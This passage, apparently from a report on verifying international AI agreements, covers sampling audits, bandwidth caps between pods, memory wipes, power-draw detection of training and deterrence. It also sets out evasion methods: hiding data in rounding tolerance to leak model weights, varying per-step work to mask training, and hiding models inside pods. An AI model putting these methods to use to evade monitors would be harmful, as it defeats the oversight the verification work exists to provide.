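The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. As with inspecting packages, 3,000 random checks without a violation give 95% confidence that violations make up less than 0.1% of the records. Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. One published method takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, so 100 GPUs could complete about 10,800 proofs a day. If none of them revealed a violation, that would give 95% confidence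 that the violation rate is below 0.028%. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long.

These percentages apply only to recorded traffic. A secret computation that sends nothing past a tap leaves no record to sample, so the verifier can't detect it by sampling more.

### Messages hidden in the model's answers

The gateway is meant to stop a prover from sending the results of secret work out of the building, but the warden cannot remove data hidden in the model's answers. When an auditor runs a model again, rounding differences can change some of the tokens, so the audit has to tolerate small mismatches. An operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bit of data in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs writing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 Mb/s this way, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three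 days.

The gateway is not sufficient alone, because a cluster's ordinary answers could hide more data than secret extraction requires. nacicankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that writes 100 million tokens a second, and estimates that secretly extracting 0.1% of its output would take 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s. If each token hid 0.1 bit, the cluster's ordinary answers could carry 10 Mb/s of hidden data.

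Repeating the computation exactly would close most of this channel. According to Cankaya, an auditor can reproduce every bit if the operator records the hardware model, the weights, the software versions, how the accelerators divided the model, and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has done this with a model of 4 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has published software that makes a much larger commercial model repeatable. The verifier would still have to look for radio, sound and power-line signals that bypass the gateway. Radio signals from a computer's memory have reached only about 1,000 bits per second at 3 metres in a laboratory, so Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below that level rather than eliminate them.

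### Limiting bandwidth between pods

A verifier could also restrict traffic without reading it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose connecting pods of chips with links that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training. Their example uses pods of 128 H100s and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Use of the link | Data rate per pod, each way |
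|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training adapted to slow links | 13.1 MB/s |
| Text inference | 85 KB/s |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB/s |

In ordinary training, each pod sends about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds. Under the adapted method, which is a rough extrapolation from smaller experiments, pods exchange a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. Even that method would run about 100 times slower under the suggested limit. Loading the model over such a link would take about 75 days, so the operator would need occasional periods of full speed, perhaps every 48 hours.

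MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. It adds that the engineering company Amodo has built a prototype that limits a single tray's bandwidth, using network cards with their own processors. The limit works on encrypted links because the device does not need to read the data.

It would be less effective if developers spent most of their training computation generating synthetic data, because generating data is inference. It also depends on pods being small, because it doesn't slow training inside a pod.

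### When a training run fits inside the boundary

Accelerator makers are building larger scale-up domains, so more work can stay inside them.

| System | Accelerators | Scale-up links |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Copper |
| Kyber NVL144, due in 2028 | 144 | Copper midplane |
| Feynman NVL1152, due in 2028 or later | 1,152 | Probably copper in each rack; fibre between racks |
| Google TPU pod | Over 9,000 | Copper in each rack; two-way fibre between racks |

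Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. A pod of 9,000 TPUs would match that cluster if each TPU did the work of 1.8 H100s. An NVL1152 would need GPUs that each did the work of 14 H100s, or it could take longer. In either system, a whole training run could finish without any traffic crossing a tap on the scale-out network.

Splitters on the fibres between an NVL1152's racks would reduce the hidden part to one rack of 144 GPUs, but the TPU pod's two-way fibres are harder to tap. nacicankaya expects edge and storage taps to become more important as copper domains grow. A training run still has to load data and save its progress, and a storage tap can record both. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a cluster could generate its own training data internally, and that an operator could disguise a model as harmless files.

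The verifier could also require the operator to wipe a pod from time to time. In Cankaya's version, the verifier fills the pod's memory and drives with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. A pod that had kept a hidden model would lack room for all the data and would have to fetch some from elsewhere, which takes longer. Wiping the memory would take tens of minutes, and the drives would take hours. An operator hiding a training run would have to save its progress outside the pod before the wipe, and a storage tap could record that transfer.

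Power measurements at the building's supply don't depend on where the links run. In training, thousands of accelerators repeat the same steps together, so their power draw rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated data to test a method that tracks this rhythm. With at least two readings a second and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide.

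They then tried eight ways to hide the training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It concealed the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, this variation also forced the operator to use 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. The results are promising for such a cheap sensor, but the detection method still needs a trial in a real data centre.

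Power readings are less reliable for measuring how much hidden work the accelerators do. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an operator who declares work in a 16-bit number format and secretly does extra work in an 8-bit format, which uses less energy per operation. Repeating the declared work lowers the paper's worst-case bound on hidden computation by about 70%, compared with checking only the declared number format. A power meter is therefore more useful alongside audits of recorded traffic.

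### Single chips and hidden sites

Most checks in switches, racks or the building apply to groups of accelerators. A gateway can disconnect a building, and a bandwidth limit can isolate a pod, but neither can stop a single GPU. They also can't enforce a rule that stays with a particular chip, such as a limit on its total operations that still applies after its owner sells it.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require operators to switch hardware off when monitoring is inadequate, with inspectors or another approved method confirming that it stays off. This works, but it also stops permitted uses.

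Inspectors also need access to the site to confirm that every cable passes through a tap, and someone has to guard the equipment afterwards. Accelerators smuggled to a secret building have no gateway, whereas a guarantee processor sealed in with the accelerator would go with it.

Finding secret sites requires other methods. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers an operator who spreads a training run over many small sites. It cites an estimate that secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million, and auditors could trace the purchases. Inspecting one site could expose the rest, and there is a precedent in the United States and Russia inspecting each other's nuclear facilities. The paper concludes that no single tool would defeat a determined state, but a combination could reveal its secret work.

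### Whether detection is enough

Cankaya argues that a verification system can deter cheating without making it impossible. A state that secretly breaks an agreement while staying in it wants to avoid being caught, so it is what cryptographers call a covert adversary. Such a state has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty were five times the expected gain, any chance of detection above 20% would be enough. The state would also have to evade the taps, audits, power meters and inspectors every time, because a single detection would expose it.

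Deterrence weakens if the state can blame a failed check on a fault. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cheating becomes safer if the verifier excuses every mismatch, but treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants long testing to establish how often innocent errors occur, and a procedure agreed in advance for investigating mismatches. The system overview does not settle the details of that procedure.

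Audits also happen after the event, so a state might finish training a dangerous model before anyone challenged the right hash. And the argument applies only while the state wants to keep its cheating secret. If it left the agreement openly, it could expel the inspectors, disconnect the gateway and keep every accelerator running. Only a control that the accelerators needed in order to run, such as an expiring licence protected by a tamper-responsive enclosure, could still limit what the state did next.
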